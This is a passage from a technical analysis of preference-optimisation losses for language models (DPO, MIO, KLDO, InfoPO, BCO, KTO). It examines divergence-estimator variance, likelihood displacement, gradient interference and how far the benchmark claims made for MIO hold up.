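| JS divergence, by logistic classification | 0.198 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| ln 2 minus the DPO loss | 0.329 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.01 |

When the distributions overlap, the logistic surrogates have little advantage, since all three standard errors are between a fifth and a third of the quantity estimated. For the well-separated Gaussians, the NWJ estimate is useless, while the other two are precise because they have almost reached their upper bound of ln 2.

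The figure of 373 is also a poor guide to a typical batch. Almost every sample from Q has a density ratio near zero, so the sampled average is usually far below 1 and the NWJ estimate is almost one nat too high. Very rarely, a sample with an enormous ratio pulls the estimate far below zero, and the estimate is unbiased only because of these rare cases. A practitioner who ran a few hundred batches would probably see none of them.

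Poole and colleagues measured these errors on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors, for which the mutual information has a formula. They increased the correlation in steps and trained a neural-network critic with batches of 64. In a harder version, they multiplied one vector by a random matrix and cubed every entry, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The InfoNCE estimates were steady but stopped rising at ln 64, or 4.16 nats, while the NWJ estimates fluctuated widely around more accurate values. A bound that interpolates between the two did best on the harder version when set close to NWJ, which raised the ceiling to 8.8 nats.

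Poole and colleagues gave each estimator its best critic, so the only remaining error came from sampling. NWJ was unbiased, but its variance was high when the mutual information was large and the batch small. Song and Ermon observe that this variance grew exponentially with the mutual information, as their theorem suggests. InfoNCE had little variance, but its bias grew linearly once the mutual information passed the ceiling. No estimator had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was high.

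Poole and colleagues also trained a critic with the JS objective and inserted it into the NWJ formula. Its estimates of the log density ratio were as accurate as those of an NWJ-trained critic and varied less. To measure a KL divergence in preference data, one could likewise train a classifier and then evaluate the NWJ bound on held-out completions, though the evaluation would still need an average of exponentials. Poole and colleagues drew unlimited fresh samples, so their experiments don't show how much a critic would overfit a fixed dataset.

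Song and Ermon tried to limit the variance by clipping the estimated density ratio to the range e^(−τ) to e^τ, but only inside the logarithm. In the example, clipping with τ = 1 cuts the variance of the exponentials from 2.92 to 0.49. It also lowers their mean from 1 to 0.79, which raises the DV estimate from 0.896 to 1.13, so the result is no longer a lower bound. They also tested whether existing estimators satisfy basic properties of mutual information, such as doubling when the data consist of two independent copies. On images, none passed every test, and the methods that estimate a density ratio directly failed the doubling test when the mutual information was high.

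A better formula cannot remove the difficulty altogether. In 2018, David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that any high-confidence lower bound that makes no assumptions about the distributions can be at most of the order of ln N, where N is the number of samples. The reason is easiest to see by mixing a little of P into Q:

Q′ = (1 − 1/N) · Q + (1/N) · P.

The mixture Q′ draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise, so P is nowhere more than N times as probable as Q′, and KL(P ‖ Q′) is at most ln N. With probability about 0.37, a sample of size N from Q′ contains no draw from P and is indistinguishable from a sample from Q. A method that often gave lower bounds above ln N for Q would therefore also give them too often for Q′, where they are false. This means that a lower bound with 95% confidence can exceed ln N at most 14% of the time. For the 64,000 pairs that Lv and colleagues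 train on, ln N is 11.1 nats.

### How far results about MINE apply to DPO

Lv and colleagues cite the variance of MINE as a reason to replace DPO with MIO. They tested MINE and the JS estimator on two correlated Gaussian variables with one negative sample (one draw from the product of the marginals). Both estimates followed the true mutual information, −½ log(1 − ρ²), as the correlation ρ changed. JS was not consistently more accurate, but the gradients for the first layer of its three-layer network varied much less. They conclude that JS is preferable when stable gradients matter more than an accurate estimate.

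"One negative sample" presumably means one per positive sample, with the average inside the logarithm taken over a batch, because the DV objective would have no upper limit with only one negative in total.

Part of the difference in gradient variance may also come from scale. When the critic is zero everywhere, the gradient of the JS objective is exactly half that of the DV objective, so its variance would be a quarter as large even if the two objectives were equally stable. Lv and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. The Adam optimiser, which they use for their language models, largely cancels a constant factor like this because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

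The more serious problem is that DPO, which is InfoNCE with two candidates, does not contain the term that makes MINE unstable. MINE divides by a sampled average of exponentials, and a few samples can dominate it. DPO's gradient for one pair is

−β · σ(T(y⁻) − T(y⁺)) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)],

and the factor in front of the bracket never exceeds β in size. InfoNCE's ceiling of log K limits how large a divergence DPO can report, but it does not stop DPO from finding its best critic.

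The corresponding factors in MIO are also at most β in size, so a result about MINE is no reason to expect steadier gradients from MIO than from DPO. Before training, when both critic values are zero, DPO weights each completion by β/2 and MIO by β/4, so their gradients differ only by a factor of two. The gradients are no longer proportional later in training, but comparing their variance would require measuring DPO itself.

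The results about MINE apply to KLDO, which uses the same bound, and to InfoPO, whose loss contains a plain average of exponentials. In KLDO, one dispreferred completion can receive almost all the weight in a batch. Its weight has no upper limit with the moving average or in InfoPO.

Even there, the noise grows as the critic improves. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (Wunder, Groß and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the variance bound for any critic. It replaces KL(P ‖ Q) with KL(G ‖ Q), where G is Q reweighted by exp(T), so the noise depends on the divergence the critic currently implies. Before training, T is zero and there is no noise. With the critic (1, 0, −1), which underestimates the example's divergence by 0.16 nats, the logarithm in the DV bound has a standard error of about 0.11 with 64 samples, compared with 0.21 for the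 best critic. A smaller β only postpones the growth in noise, since the best critic is the log density ratio whatever β is.

Wunder and colleagues also propose an estimator that replaces the logarithm of the average with a rescaled average of log(1 + exp(T)). This function, which the JS surrogate also uses to penalise high critic values, reduces the effect of a single extreme value. The rescaling keeps their estimate a lower bound on KL, but one of its constants depends on the mean of exp(T), which was already the hard quantity to estimate.

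### Pairs drawn from one sampler

All the variance results depend on how far apart D+ and D- are, which depends on how the pairs were made. In the standard recipe, two completions of a prompt are sampled independently from one model p, and a labeller picks the better one. Let w(y, y′) be the probability that the labeller picks y over y′, and let W(y), the average win rate of y, be the mean of w(y, y′) over y′ drawn from p.

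The preferred completion can be y in two ways: y is the first draw and wins, or it is the second draw and wins. Each has probability p(y) · W(y), so

D+(y) = 2 · p(y) · W(y) and D-(y) = 2 · p(y) · (1 − W(y)).

Adding the two and halving gives M = p, so the mixture is the sampler itself. Dividing them gives

D+(y) / D-(y) = W(y) / (1 − W(y)),

the odds that y beats a random completion from the same model.

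The Bradley-Terry reward is different because it describes a contest against one particular opponent, in which y beats y′ with probability w(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Averaging over opponents compresses differences in reward. When the reward of y rises by a small amount, the log-odds of its average win rate W rise by that amount times 1 − Var(w)/(W(1 − W)), where the variance is over opponents. This factor is less than 1 whenever the opponents differ in reward, and equals 1 otherwise.

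Suppose the three completions have probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 under p, as they do under M in the running example, and rewards 1.79, 0 and −1.79. The policies in the table are optimal at β = 1 with p as the reference.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated reward | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Average win rate | 0.773 | 0.5 | 0.227 |
| Density ratio D+/D- | 3.40 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Best DPO policy | 0.854 | 0.122 | 0.024 |
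| Best KLDO or BCO policy | 0.747 | 0.188 | 0.065 |
| Best MIO policy, equal to D+ | 0.541 | 0.300 | 0.159 |

DPO, KLDO and BCO have the same optimal policy when the two completions in a pair are independent draws from D+ and D-. Here their optimal policies differ, because labelling makes the two completions dependent. DPO uses the pairing and recovers the reward, whereas KLDO and BCO use only information about which completions tend to win. A small β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.1, training changes the odds of y₁ against y₂ by a factor of about 60 million under DPO and about 200,000 under KLDO and BCO.

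MIO's best policy is again D+, because the reference equals M here too. Since D+ = p · 2W, this policy behaves like sampling two completions from the reference and returning the one the labeller would prefer. If a consistent ranking decides every comparison, this policy beats a fresh sample from the reference two-thirds of the time.

The identity also shows how much sampling noise to expect. With a consistent ranking and no ties, W is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under p, and KL(D+ ‖ D-) is exactly 1 nat for any model or prompt. Pairs from one sampler are therefore far below the 20 nats that would require hundreds of millions of samples. But the density ratio W/(1 − W) has no upper limit. Its variance under D- is infinite because a few completions that lost would have beaten almost anything else. The estimates still converge, though slightly more slowly than usual. Inconsistent labels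 make such completions less extreme.

Comparing D+ with M instead of D- removes this problem, because the ratio D+/M = 2W cannot exceed 2. Its variance under M is 1/3 for a consistent ranking and cannot exceed 1 for any D+ and D-. Using the mixture would therefore keep MIO's noise low even with the DV bound, so the choice of comparison distribution is a better argument for MIO's stability than the Gaussian test. The drawback is that the quantity to estimate is smaller, since KL(D+ ‖ M) is only 0.193 nats here.

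KTO has a different problem with data of this kind. Its constant z₀ should be the average log-ratio over the policy's own completions, but the batch formula that Haldar and colleagues give averages over completions in the dataset. If the reference model generated those completions, the expected value of the batch average is minus the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is negative whenever the policy has changed. KTO sets negative estimates to zero. For the DPO policy in the table, the correct value at β = 1 is 0.59, but the batch average would be around −0.90.

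### Completions from other models

Public datasets seldom follow this recipe exactly. In UltraFeedback-Binarized, the four completions of each prompt come from various models. Even if all four were independent draws from one sampler, M would differ from the sampler's distribution, because the dataset pairs the best completion with a random one of the rest. With consistent scores, the best completions would be twice as common in M as in the sampler's output, and the worst only two-thirds as common. The exact match between MIO's best policy and D+ therefore fails. It would fail anyway because the reference model did not write the completions.

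The difference is larger when one model writes the preferred completions and another the dispreferred ones. In Haldar and colleagues' preference dataset, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers to the harmless prompts and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the dispreferred ones. The density ratio is then the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so its logarithm includes differences in wording as well as quality. If the two models differed by 0.1 nats per token, the divergence for a 200-token answer would be 20 nats. Even a perfect estimator could not establish a divergence that large from the dataset's 1,256 prompts, because ln 1,256 is 7.1.

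Their other dataset, which pairs compliance with refusal, is more extreme because the dispreferred answer to every harmless prompt is the same refusal sentence. If that exact sentence never appears among the preferred answers, the KL divergence is infinite and the JS divergence is ln 2, and both values follow from how the dataset was built. Training can still teach the model when to refuse, but the loss on these prompts measures only how far training has progressed towards a known limit.

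Using other models' completions also leaves the critic untested on the policy's own outputs, which matter most. If the policy writes in a different style from the dataset, the probabilities of its outputs can rise or fall with little effect on the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the reference on the preferred completions first. This brings the policy's outputs closer to the data, but it also moves the reference from something like M towards D+, so the preference counts twice. In the original example, with independent draws and β = 1, the best DPO policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.85 when the reference is M and 0.92 when it is D+.

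## How each surrogate changes the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred completions

Two losses with the same optimal policy can change probabilities differently during training, because each step follows the gradient of the loss at the current policy. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred completion along with that of the dispreferred one, a well-known fault called likelihood displacement.

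Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, described three symptoms: the probability of dispreferred completions drops very fast, the loss gradually stops guiding the preferred ones, and probability moves to completions that appear nowhere in the data. Preferred completions that start to become less probable also tend to keep falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred completions through four epochs of DPO. Of those that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, the paper's own loss, the figure was 4.21%.

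A fall in the preferred completion's probability, known as displacement, isn't always harmful, since the lost probability may go to an equally good paraphrase. It matters more in mathematics, where few completions are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement with the weaker mathematical reasoning that several groups found after DPO.

### The weight on each log-probability

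For a given pair, the losses in this report depend on the policy only through the log-probabilities of the two completions. By the chain rule, a gradient step therefore moves the parameters in the direction

w⁺ · ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − w⁻ · ∇log π(y⁻ | x).

The weight w⁺ is how strongly the loss pushes up the probability of the preferred completion, and w⁻ is how strongly it pushes down the probability of the dispreferred one. The choice of loss affects only these two weights.

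T⁺ and T⁻ are the critic's values on the preferred and dispreferred completions. In MIO, for example, T⁺ appears in log(1 + e^(−T⁺)), whose derivative is σ(T⁺) − 1, and in ½ log(1 + e^(T⁺)), whose derivative is ½σ(T⁺). These derivatives sum to 1.5σ(T⁺) − 1. Flipping the sign and multiplying by β, because T⁺ is β times a log-ratio, gives w⁺ = β(1 − 1.5σ(T⁺)).

The last three columns give w⁺ and w⁻ as multiples of β, with β = 1 for InfoPO. These weights apply to a batch in which every pair has the same two critic values. This assumption affects KLDO and BCO because their weights depend on batch averages.

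| Loss | w⁺ | w⁻ | Both critics 0 | Preferred 0, dispreferred −5 | Both critics −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(T⁻ − T⁺) | βσ(T⁻ − T⁺) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.007, 0.007 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| KLDO | β | β exp(T⁻) / average of exp(T) over D- | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| InfoPO | 1 | exp(T⁻) | 1, 1 | 1, 0.007 | 1, 0.007 |
| BCO | βσ(δ − T⁺) | βσ(T⁻ − δ) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.076, 0.076 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| MIO | β(1 − 1.5σ(T⁺)) | ½βσ(T⁻) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.003 | 0.99, 0.003 |

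Before training, both critics are zero and the two weights are equal under every loss. The first gradient step therefore has the same direction for all five losses and differs only in size. If that step lowers the probability of the preferred completion under DPO, it also does so under the other four, so a better surrogate can help only after the first step.

When the dispreferred critic has reached −5 and the preferred one is still at 0, DPO's upward weight on the preferred completion is almost zero, while KLDO, InfoPO and MIO keep theirs at full strength. BCO's has dropped to 15% of its starting value, because its constant δ has moved to −2.5, halfway between the two critic values. If only this pair had changed in a large batch, δ would still be near zero and BCO would keep its full upward weight of 0.5. The downward weight on the dispreferred completion would then be about 0.007 for both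 BCO and KLDO.

In the last column, both completions have lost probability equally. The weights of DPO, KLDO and BCO are back at their starting values, because all three ignore a constant shift of the critic, so nothing in them counteracts a common fall. Under InfoPO and MIO, the push down has nearly gone while the push up remains, and in MIO the push up has grown fourfold. This resistance to a common fall is the main practical difference between the surrogates. The choice between KL and Jensen-Shannon does not determine it, since InfoPO uses KL like KLDO, and MIO uses Jensen-Shannon like BCO.

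### The exploding gradient

The most common explanation for the joint fall is that the gradient on the dispreferred completion explodes. Yan and colleagues differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the derivatives have the ratio

|∂L/∂π(y⁻)| / |∂L/∂π(y⁺)| = π(y⁺)/π(y⁻).

If the dispreferred completion is a thousand times less likely than the preferred one, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to its probability is a thousand times larger. As the dispreferred completion's probability approaches zero, its derivative goes to infinity while the preferred completion's derivative goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing dispreferred completions. Lv and colleagues repeat the calculation to argue for MIO.

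The calculation is correct, but training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. A small parameter change that alters log π(y⁻) by a given amount alters π(y⁻) by that amount times π(y⁻), and this tiny factor of π(y⁻) cancels the huge derivative. The derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite throughout training, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also shows.

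Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument, expecting the gradient, written as ∇π(y⁻)/π(y⁻), to become extremely large as the denominator vanishes, but the numerator shrinks in proportion. For a single token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) has length at most √2, however rare the token. They are still right that InfoPO lowers the probability of dispreferred completions more gently, because its weight exp(T⁻) shrinks as the completion becomes rarer.

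Cho and colleagues attribute the effect to the concavity of the logarithm, which magnifies changes in the probability of the rarer completion. This explanation also depends on measuring changes in probabilities. They add that if the pair's total probability falls, other completions must gain what it loses, which holds for any loss function because probabilities sum to one.

MIO is evidence against the exploding-gradient explanation. As π(y⁻) approaches zero, MIO's derivative with respect to π(y⁻) scales as π(y⁻)^(β−1), just as DPO's does. It goes to infinity if β is below 1, a condition that Yan and colleagues state for DPO. At β = 1 the MIO derivative tends to 1/(2π_ref(y⁻)), and above 1 it tends to zero. Lv and colleagues claim the infinite limit for MIO without this condition and present it as an advantage because it gives a strong corrective signal against dispreferred completions. But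 the same infinite derivative cannot both explain DPO's failure and be an advantage of MIO. MIO's derivative with respect to log π(y⁻) also tends to zero as π(y⁻) does.

As Lv and colleagues say, DPO's gradient on the preferred completion shrinks while MIO's does not. But DPO's gradient on the dispreferred completion shrinks equally fast, so the shrinking alone cannot explain why the preferred completion's probability falls.

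### Interference between completions

If every completion of every prompt had its own logit, a small DPO step on a single pair could not lower the preferred completion's probability. The step would raise the preferred logit and lower the dispreferred one by the same amount, so the preferred log-probability would change in proportion to 1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻), which is always positive. The preferred probability can therefore fall only if completions are connected, as they are in a neural network, where all outputs share parameters.

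Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out the effect for one pair. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters, and ρ the cosine of the angle between them. For very small steps, the log-probabilities change at the rates

preferred: w⁺‖s⁺‖² − w⁻ρ‖s⁺‖‖s⁻‖

dispreferred: w⁺ρ‖s⁺‖‖s⁻‖ − w⁻‖s⁻‖².

In each line, one term is the completion's own push and the other is interference from its partner. When ρ is positive, which Chen and colleagues find is typical, there are three possible outcomes:

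| Ratio w⁺/w⁻ | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Below ρ‖s⁻‖/‖s⁺‖ | Falls | Falls |
| Between the two limits | Rises or stays level | Falls or stays level |
| Above ‖s⁻‖/(ρ‖s⁺‖) | Rises | Rises |

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to 2025 work on "gradient entanglement", which compared the inner product of the two gradients with their squared lengths.

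Suppose the dispreferred gradient is twice as long as the preferred one and ρ is 0.6. The limits are then 1.2 and 3.33. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both log-probabilities fall, the preferred one by about 0.36 nats for every 5 nats that the dispreferred one falls. InfoPO also starts at 1, but its ratio is exp(−T⁻), which passes 1.2 when T⁻ reaches −0.18. By then the preferred log-probability has fallen by less than 0.01 nats, and it starts to recover. If the gradients kept their lengths and angle, T⁻ would settle near −1.2, where the ratio reaches 3.33 and the interference stops the dispreferred log-probability from falling further.

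This analysis also explains why the problem appears when the dispreferred completion is improbable, without assuming an infinite gradient. The logit gradient has length at most 0.14 for a token with probability 0.9, and between about 1 and 1.4 for a token with probability 0.01. Improbable completions therefore tend to have longer gradients, which raises the limit that DPO's fixed ratio has to exceed. Training makes this worse because it keeps lowering the dispreferred completion's probability.

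Yan and colleagues' experiment with language models fits this account. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In one condition, the policy generated eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and worst. In the others, textbook solutions replaced the preferred answers, answers from Qwen1.5-7B replaced the dispreferred ones, or both. The dispreferred log-probability fell most slowly when the policy had generated both completions, and this condition also gave the best scores.

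Yan and colleagues, Lv and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues all point out that the two completions often share tokens. Under DPO, an identical opening can't cause the interference. The same token after the same context has the same gradient in both completions, and the two weights are equal, so the contributions cancel. The interference must come from tokens after the first difference, where similar words appear in slightly different contexts. Under InfoPO and MIO, the contributions from the shared opening don't cancel once the weights differ, and the net effect is to push its probability up.

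Chen and colleagues tested the role of the weights using reward calibration, which leaves the loss value unchanged but rescales the two weights so that their ratio equals ‖s⁻‖/‖s⁺‖, the middle of the desired range on a logarithmic scale. On Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, uncalibrated DPO often lowered the probabilities of both completions. Calibration made it more common for only the dispreferred completion's probability to fall, and results were similar on models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the balance of the weights contributes to both probabilities falling.

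Separate terms for the two completions do not guarantee a good balance between them. DDRO, a density-ratio loss whose weights are similar to InfoPO's, left the desired range on Pythia-2.8B. CPO, which adds a likelihood term for the preferred completion to a DPO-like loss, sometimes raised the probabilities of both completions. DIL-BCE, which is BCO with β = 1 and δ fixed at zero, did well on Mistral-7B. That result may not extend to BCO with a moving δ, because fixing δ makes the loss resist a fall in both probabilities together, and BCO lacks this resistance.

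The analysis of a single pair leaves out interference between pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used 64 prompts to compare DPO updates on isolated examples with updates on many examples together. The isolated updates had the expected effects. Training on the larger set also raised the probability of completions similar in meaning to the preferred one, and the paper suggests that this can lower the probability of the preferred completions. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* lists other proposed causes of such a decrease, including the initial fine-tuned model, limited model capacity and a "squeezing effect", in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely. These causes are compatible with one another, and no experiment described here measures how much each contributes.

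### MIO's stopping point

MIO limits a preferred completion's probability to 2^(1/β) times the reference's. The weight w⁺ is zero at that limit, where T⁺ = ln 2, and negative above it, so training pushes the probability back down.

Lv and colleagues searched β values of 5 to 10, with log-probabilities averaged over tokens. At these values, the geometric mean of the token probabilities may rise by 7% to 15%. Language models can easily reach this increase, unlike the doubling that β = 1 would require. Over 200 tokens, the increase still multiplies the completion's probability by between a million and a trillion, so the limit restrains overfitting only loosely.

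### The toy experiment

Yan and colleagues built a model small enough that researchers can track every probability, and Lv and colleagues reused it to compare DPO with MIO. It has 4 prompts and 10 completions, and a three-layer network gives the probability of each completion for each prompt. Completions 1 to 4 are the preferred completions for the four prompts, 5 to 8 are dispreferred, and 9 and 10 never appear in the preference data. Each training pair consists of a prompt's preferred completion and another completion drawn at random from the batch.

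In the four starting conditions, the preferred and dispreferred completions each begin with either a high or a low probability. In Yan and colleagues' version, high is 0.12, to imitate completions the policy would write itself, and low is 0.02, to imitate text from elsewhere. When both started at 0.12, DPO raised the preferred completion's probability to a peak of about 0.6, but it then declined. Little probability went to the unseen completions. The symptoms were more severe in the other three conditions.

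In Lv and colleagues' version, DPO converged smoothly when the preferred and dispreferred completions both started with moderate probabilities. When the dispreferred completions started out very improbable, the probabilities of both fell together. This did not happen with MIO in any of the four conditions, and Lv and colleagues describe MIO as "entirely immune" to the problem.

The table of weights predicts this advantage, but the experiment does not show that the Jensen-Shannon surrogate causes it, since any loss that resists a joint fall in the preferred and dispreferred probabilities might do as well. A comparison with InfoPO, or with DPO plus an ordinary likelihood term, would help settle this. The starting conditions also differ in how much probability the two unseen completions share, which is 0.84 when each of the eight listed completions starts at 0.02 and 0.04 when each starts at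 0.12. In the first case, probability may flow to the unseen completions partly because they already hold most of it.

The model is also trained on the same few examples for hundreds of epochs, whereas Lv and colleagues train their language models for one. Yan and colleagues present the model as a deliberate exaggeration and suggest thinking of its completions as tokens, which recur often in real training.

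### Training curves on Mistral-7B

Lv and colleagues also trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback-Binarized and plotted the critic's average value for preferred and dispreferred completions. Under MIO, the preferred average rose and the dispreferred average fell slightly. Under DPO and two related losses, IPO and ORPO, both averages fell.

The submission also compares MIO with NCA-Pair, an earlier loss based on noise-contrastive estimation, and reports that MIO raised the preferred critic more and lowered the dispreferred critic more. But the open-source training library TRL implements NCA-Pair with the same three logistic terms and coefficients as MIO, so the gap between the curves probably comes from the settings. Lv and colleagues searched β from 0.01 to 0.15 for NCA and from 5 to 10 for MIO.

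Xiao and colleagues' curves give weaker support to their claim that InfoPO prevents the preferred completion from losing probability. According to their captions, the preferred likelihood still declined on both Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, though less than under DPO. Some early decline is expected because InfoPO and DPO begin in the same direction. But in the single-pair calculation the dip was brief, so a lasting decline suggests interference between pairs or changes in the gradients during training.

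### Starvation and the limits of the base model

Reinforcement learning often cannot teach a model an answer it almost never produces. Lv and colleagues blame the Donsker-Varadhan (DV) surrogate for this "starvation", but their theorems about it assume that the answer is absent from the data.

Suppose instead that a dataset includes the answer as a preferred completion. KLDO, which uses the DV bound directly, then weights the answer's log-probability by β, however improbable the answer is. DPO weights it by β/2 at the start of training. Both methods therefore apply a substantial upward gradient to the answer's own logit, and the starvation disappears even though the surrogate has not changed.

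Conversely, the same starvation occurs without any DV bound. If a policy samples its own completions and maximises the average reward, the derivative with respect to the logit of an answer y\* is

π(y\* | x) · [r(x, y\*) − average reward].

This also shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability, because the policy can only learn from an answer after sampling it. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million and the policy draws 64 samples per prompt, the answer would turn up in about one of every 15,600 passes over the prompt. Lv and colleagues note that practitioners address this with a "cold start", which raises the probability of correct answers before reinforcement learning begins. A cold start changes what the policy samples but not the objective, so its success also points to sampling as the cause.

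The dataset matters in the same way for DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good completion that the comparisons do not cover. This is true of the direct gradient, but updates to shared parameters can change that probability indirectly. In the sampling-quality experiment, completions similar to the preferred one also gained probability. Lv and colleagues' proofs exclude such generalisation because they track only the answer's own logit.

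In the first version of their paper, Lv and colleagues concluded more broadly that RLHF "does not fundamentally extend a base model's capabilities". They define a model as capable of answering a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero. They argue that the chosen model is a reweighted reference, so an answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. The argument is valid but doesn't apply in practice. A softmax gives every string some probability, so by this definition every base model can already answer every question. The chosen model is also not a reweighted reference for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the preferred completions.

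The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities in a useful sense. Lv and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that the reasoning paths of models trained with automatically checked rewards fall largely within what their base models already sample. But in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt.

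A model can fail every attempt at a problem and still have a nonzero probability of solving it. For example, a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. Long training can find and reinforce such rare successes, so the two results may differ mainly in how much each training run sampled. Neither result depends on the DV surrogate, since both concern policies that learn from rewards on their own samples.

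## Benchmark comparisons of the resulting training methods

Two sets of experiments bear most directly on the choice between the Donsker-Varadhan (DV) and Jensen-Shannon (JS) surrogates, and they appear to disagree. Lv and colleagues found that MIO, a JS loss, outperformed DPO on mathematics and reasoning tests. Haldar and colleagues favour KLDO, a DV loss, over the JS-based BCO in safety training. Both results compare complete training methods, and the surrogate is only one part of each method.

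### MIO on mathematics and reasoning tests

Lv and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning, for one pass over the 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback-Binarized. They compared MIO with DPO, KTO and seven other losses on eight tests. Most of the tests were in mathematics, and the others covered medical question answering (MultiMedQA) and reasoning about long narratives (MuSR). UltraFeedback consists of general instructions, so these tests mostly measure whether preference training preserves or improves skills it does not directly teach. None of them measures whether people prefer the trained model's answers.

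The table gives percentages correct. The "best rival" is the highest score among the other losses.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | KTO | Best rival | MIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks MATH | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 (SimPO) | 0.21 |
| Minerva Math | 8.80 | 8.14 | 10.38 | 10.38 (KTO) | 9.08 |
| MultiMedQA | 49.03 | 49.21 | 49.76 | 49.76 (KTO) | 49.82 |
| MathQA | 29.91 | 30.72 | 30.56 | 30.93 (SimPO) | 30.96 |
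| GSM8K | 32.29 | 36.47 | 41.75 | 41.75 (KTO) | 40.16 |
| AQuA-RAT | 19.29 | 19.69 | 21.65 | 24.80 (ORPO) | 24.83 |
| MATH-Hard | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.43 | 3.43 (KTO) | 3.57 |
| MuSR | 39.94 | 43.65 | 43.39 | 43.65 (DPO) | 43.42 |

MIO scores highest on five of the eight tests, but never by more than 0.14 points. KTO beats it by larger margins on Minerva Math and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Across all the tests, MIO averages 25.3 and KTO 25.1.

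GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so the standard error is about 1.3 points for a score near 40% and about 1.9 points for the difference between two such scores. MIO's 3.7-point lead over DPO is about two standard errors, and its deficit against KTO is less than one. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but Lv and colleagues report only total scores.

AQuA-RAT is much smaller, with 254 five-option algebra questions. Guessing would score 20%, and each question is worth 0.39 points. ORPO's score of 24.80 corresponds to 63 correct answers. MIO's 24.83 does not match any whole number of correct answers, since 64 would give 25.20, and Lv and colleagues do not explain the figure. If MIO's score also represents 63 correct answers, the two losses tie.

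The Hendrycks MATH scores are not useful for comparing the methods. On the standard test set of 5,000 competition problems, 0.04% is two correct answers and 0.21% is about ten. A second model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also scores 0.04% before further training, yet it scores 49.47% on MATH-Hard, which consists of the hardest problems from the same collection. A model that solves about half of the hardest problems would not fail almost the entire test, so the near-zero scores almost certainly come from how the evaluation prompts the model or extracts its answers.

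MIO does better on the other two models, coming first on seven of the eight tests with LLaMA3-8B and on all eight with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across all three models it beats DPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. This consistency is better evidence for MIO than the margin on any single test.

Lv and colleagues give one score for each combination of model, loss and test, with no error bars or repeated training runs. In the preprint's conference checklist, they answer "Yes" to whether the paper reports statistical significance and refer to their experiments section, which contains no such information.

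Repeated runs would be especially useful for the baselines, because some of them did very badly. IPO reduced Mistral's GSM8K score from 32.29 to 3.71, and KTO reduced LLaMA3's MultiMedQA score from 56.84 to 31.36. Drops this large suggest unsuitable settings or failed runs. The hyperparameter searches covered five learning rates and each loss's own parameters, with up to 20 combinations for MIO, 15 for DPO and 60 for SimPO. MIO therefore did not benefit from an unusually large search. Lv and colleagues don't report which scores they used to choose among the combinations.

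### NCA as a check on the settings

The NCA baseline can help separate the effect of MIO's loss from that of its settings. TRL's NCA-Pair has the same formula as MIO, and Lv and colleagues built their training code on the alignment handbook, which uses TRL. The NCA and MIO scores therefore presumably come from the same loss, but with different values of β and perhaps different treatments of length.

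These are the averages over the eight tests:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA | MIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 27.5 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.9 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 40.1 |

Over all 24 comparisons, MIO leads DPO by an average of 2.21 points and NCA by 2.24. If NCA and MIO are the same loss, the JS surrogate did no better than DPO with NCA's settings. In that case, MIO's advantage comes from its settings or from the combination of loss and settings, not from the surrogate alone.

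The β values make this plausible, since Lv and colleagues searched up to 10 for MIO but only up to 0.15 for NCA and 0.1 for DPO. They do not make clear whether they averaged log-probabilities over tokens for every loss.

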